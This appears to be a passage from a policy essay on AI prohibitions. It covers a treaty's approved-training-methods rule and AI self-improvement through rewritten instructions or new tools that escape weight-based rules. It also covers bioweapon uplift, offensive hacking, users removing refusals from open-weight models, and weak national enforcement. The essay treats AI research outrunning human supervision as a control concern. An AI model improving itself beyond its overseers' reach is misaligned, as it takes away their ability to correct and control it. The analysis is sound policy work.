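The model treaty's list of approved methods avoids this problem because it applies no matter who discovers a method. If an AI discovered a better training method, nobody could use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had approved it. Each round of improvement would have to wait for approval, so the AI could not speed up the cycle by itself. The rule would delay the use of people's discoveries just as much, which is a serious drawback for a company that believes its own researchers are careful.

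Regulating the training run also has a practical advantage, because large runs need many chips, which inspectors can find. But an agent can improve without any training, for instance by rewriting its instructions or building itself better tools. The treaty's rules on training methods do not cover this kind of improvement, because they leave out techniques, such as prompting, that do not change the weights. The bill's trait about modifying functions might cover it, but might also cover an agent that keeps notes on how to do its job better.

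A workable definition is therefore possible, at least for large training runs, but getting companies to accept it would be harder. Companies want AI to do research because it works faster than people, and critics fear that this same speed will make the research too fast for people to supervise. Autonomous weapons present the same difficulty.

### Biological weapons and hacking

Among the bill's other traits, help with biological weapons is fairly narrow. Most states have already renounced these weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, so a government would find it hard to defend a right to AI that helps people make them. But legitimate medical research can require similar help. Sanders's office cites AI's use in creating new viruses as a danger, but researchers can also design viruses to kill harmful bacteria. A vaccine developer and a weapons maker may ask many of the same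 questions about how a virus infects cells.

Vaccine developers and people planning a biological attack do not ask all the same questions. A vaccine developer rarely needs advice on spreading a disease through a city, so an AI developer could train a model to refuse such requests with little loss to medicine. "Uplift" is harder to define, because it compares what a person can do with the model to what they could do without it. A model may give a novice a great deal of help and an experienced virologist none, so a ban would have to specify whom the model must not help, and how much more it may tell them than a textbook would. It would also have to deal with open-weight models, whose users can remove the refusals.

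Offensive hacking is hard to separate from defensive security work. A model that finds software flaws and shows how to exploit them can help a defender repair them, but it can also help an attacker. The difference is whether the computer's owner has agreed, which depends on the user and not on the model. Governments also want the capability for spying and war, whereas they have mostly given up biological weapons. A ban on unauthorised attacks would add little to existing law, and a ban on models capable of attacks would also take those models away from defenders.

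### National rules and capability red lines

Much of the international debate, including the Global Call for AI Red Lines, is about what AI systems should not be able to do. Most of the national prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected instead restrict what people may do with AI, so they match those red lines poorly.

The institutions that would enforce a capability ban are also weak. Sixteen of the study's twenty jurisdictions had rules in at least three of the four areas it covered: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious-incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on what they found.

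The study leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so it cannot show whether the two governments that matter most are better prepared. California's law on frontier AI, which the study mentions for comparison, imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations but does not prohibit such models.

Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can fill many of these gaps before they agree on which capabilities to prohibit. That order seems right, because a country whose evaluators cannot act on a test result could not enforce a capability ban it had signed.
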